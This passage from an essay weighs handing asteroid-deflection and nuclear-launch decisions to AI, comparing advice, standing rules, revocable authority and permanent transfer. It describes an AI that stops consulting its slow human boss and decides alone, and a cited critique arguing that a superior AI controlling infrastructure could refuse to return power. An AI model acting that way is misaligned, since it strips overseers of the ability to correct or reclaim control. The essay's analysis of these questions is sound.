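Any extra deaths that result from the Pope's bar are easier to avoid with weapons than with asteroids, because governments can give up weapons but can't remove the threat from asteroids. If a machine would launch by mistake less often than an officer, a government that kept the officer would be accepting extra expected deaths, but it could avoid them by giving up the weapons. In the same speech, Leo encouraged governments to move towards banning lethal autonomous weapons.

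Some of his other points are about outcomes. He says a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an extremely powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. He also wants international institutions through which people can examine and challenge decisions about AI. These could prevent mistakes as well as give people a say.

### Whether delegating is a way of being in control

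People often hand over a decision to get what they want. A passenger who hires a pilot controls the destination without touching the instruments. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, humanity could control its fate without directly controlling any AI. A government that told a machine to keep asteroids away, and could rely on it to do so, would have more control than one that flew its own missions and failed to deflect them.

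The definition also explains how people can keep control of some things while giving up control of others. Chin and colleagues point out that control exists at different levels. A council that no longer chooses the spacecraft might still decide how much risk of an impact the world should accept. Control also depends on whom we are asking about, so a country can control its launch machine while the people in range of the missiles do not.

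But Chin and colleagues say that to be in control, people must be able to change their goals as well as set them. A standing instruction to protect the largest number of people might seem right until it means sacrificing a small country. People were delegating only if they can then change the instruction. Otherwise, they have lost control over this goal even though they chose it.

The Forethought podcast discusses whether to keep a handover reversible or to "tie ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus had his sailors do to him so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The image fits a temporary handover better than a permanent one, because the sailors untied Odysseus once the danger had passed. He also gave up only his own freedom, whereas a generation that handed over control permanently would bind those who voted against it and everyone born later. A permanent handover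 might be an exercise of control by the people who chose it, but it would be imposed on everyone else.

A handover might also happen without anyone choosing it. Bentham's Bulldog compares a gradual handover to the way each generation takes over from the last, although they expect some definite steps, such as giving AIs control of the legal system. A guest on the podcast Clearer Thinking imagines a less visible process, in which an AI works much faster than its human boss. If it has to wait hours or days for each answer, it will probably stop asking and make most of the choices itself, even though the boss still has all the formal authority.

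### What each kind of delegation keeps

Delegation can be limited in several ways:

| Form | What the machine decides | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Officially nothing | A human decides each case and can answer for it |
| Standing rule | How the rule applies to each case | A say on the rule and the power to change it |
| Revocable authority | What to do in each case | The power to take the authority back |
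| Permanent transfer | Everything in its area | The fact that some people once chose it |

Advice can preserve most of what people value about a human decision. A president who thinks hard about a machine's advice can still bear the weight of the decision, act for the right reasons and take the blame. But advice gives the public no larger say, and it can turn into delegation. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno count it as delegation when someone bases an important decision on an AI's answer with little checking, comparison or thought. They say that a human in the loop needs the time, information, incentives and engagement to contest the system's recommendations. Developers' values may also influence decisions through the system without anyone noticing. But they also point out that AI advice can improve poor decisions and show people options they wouldn't have considered.

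Having a machine apply a standing rule gives people a more equal say. Everyone could vote on when to launch a deflection mission and how to share the risks, and the machine would treat each country as the rule required. People would also have made the hard choices themselves. But no human would judge the particular case, so there would be no chance of mercy. That matters little for an asteroid whose orbit is well known, but more for a missile alert, where the rule might not fit what is happening. For example, a rule written before 1983 might not have allowed for Petrov's reason for doubting the alert he saw, which was that a real attack was unlikely to involve only five missiles.

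If people can revoke an AI's authority, they can deal with cases that no rule foresaw. They also keep what Dahl wanted from delegation, the ability to take power back, and the Swiss research suggests that this right may matter to people even if they seldom use it. Bentham's Bulldog favours making an early handover reversible through a legal process like a constitutional convention. In its critique of the essay, the AI calls this reversibility illusory, because no legal process could force a vastly more intelligent AI that controlled the infrastructure to give up power. For a limited asteroid system, people could make the right to revoke more than a formality by keeping independent telescopes, a trained crew and a way to switch the machine off.

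Revoking a machine's authority also doesn't undo what it has already done. If it deflects a harmless asteroid, governments lose only the cost of the mission and can then revoke its authority. But a mistaken missile launch may kill everyone who could do so. Being able to revoke a machine's authority over nuclear weapons therefore gives little protection unless people can also stop each launch.

Bentham's Bulldog opposes such a veto once AIs decide better than people. They compare it to letting a beginner veto the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. But a chess player has to make some move, while a government facing a possible false alarm can safely do nothing. A human veto on launches would give the same kind of protection as the machine that can only block them. The chess comparison fits asteroids better, since a mistaken veto leaves the asteroid on course to hit Earth.

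Permanently handing these decisions to AI would keep almost nothing that people value about the process. Supporters have to show that being able to take power back is dangerous, perhaps because a future dictator could do so. Bentham's Bulldog also doubts that leaving power with humans, who might later pass it to AI, is less risky than giving it to AI, which might later pass it back, since humans have sometimes kept harmful institutions for very long periods. But people who keep power now can still hand it over later, whereas people who give it up may depend on the AI to return it.

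The law may also favour caution about irreversible steps. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states have a duty under international law to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, even though scientists disagree about how large the risk is. They are writing about regulating AI development, but the same caution seems to apply to giving AI permanent control. However, caution can also be a reason against keeping a more dangerous human system, since that could lead to an irreversible catastrophe too.

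### Which objections better AI would remove

If a machine were certain never to make a mistake, be hacked or pursue hidden aims, many objections to letting it decide would disappear. Nobody would need a human to catch its errors, and the added risk of keeping humans in control would depend only on how often humans fail. People also couldn't object that the machine might launch or hold fire wrongly, at least where they agreed on what was correct.

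More reliable AI might make other worries about outcomes worse. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, describes a loss of human agency in which people delegate key decisions to AI and may come to feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape a fulfilling life or become "cognitively enfeebled". If the machine were more reliable, people would have less reason to practise making decisions or to check the machine's. Reliability also doesn't protect people from the machine's owners, because a machine that always did what its owner wanted would be more dangerous in a dictator's hands than one that often failed.

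Objections about process apply even if the machine makes no mistakes. If people are owed a say, using even a perfect machine without their approval wrongs them. If only a human can take responsibility for a killing, making the machine more accurate doesn't answer the objection. But these objections require different responses. A vote on a standing rule could give people the say they were owed without satisfying the Pope. If a president launched alone, that could meet the demand for human responsibility, but nobody else would have had a say.

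Better AI also changes how many expected deaths would result from acting on these objections. In the example, human control carries a 1 in 1,000 risk. If the machine improved until it carried almost no risk, keeping humans in control would add nearly 8 million expected deaths instead of 4 million. But AI advice could make human control safer too. If it reduced the human risk to 1 in 1,900 while the machine's risk stayed at 1 in 2,000, human control would add only about 210,000 expected deaths. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that advice can make human control as safe as the machine, because people ignore moral advice they don't like, such as advice about the suffering of wild animals. That is less of a problem with an asteroid, because nearly everyone wants it to miss and only needs to know how to make that happen.
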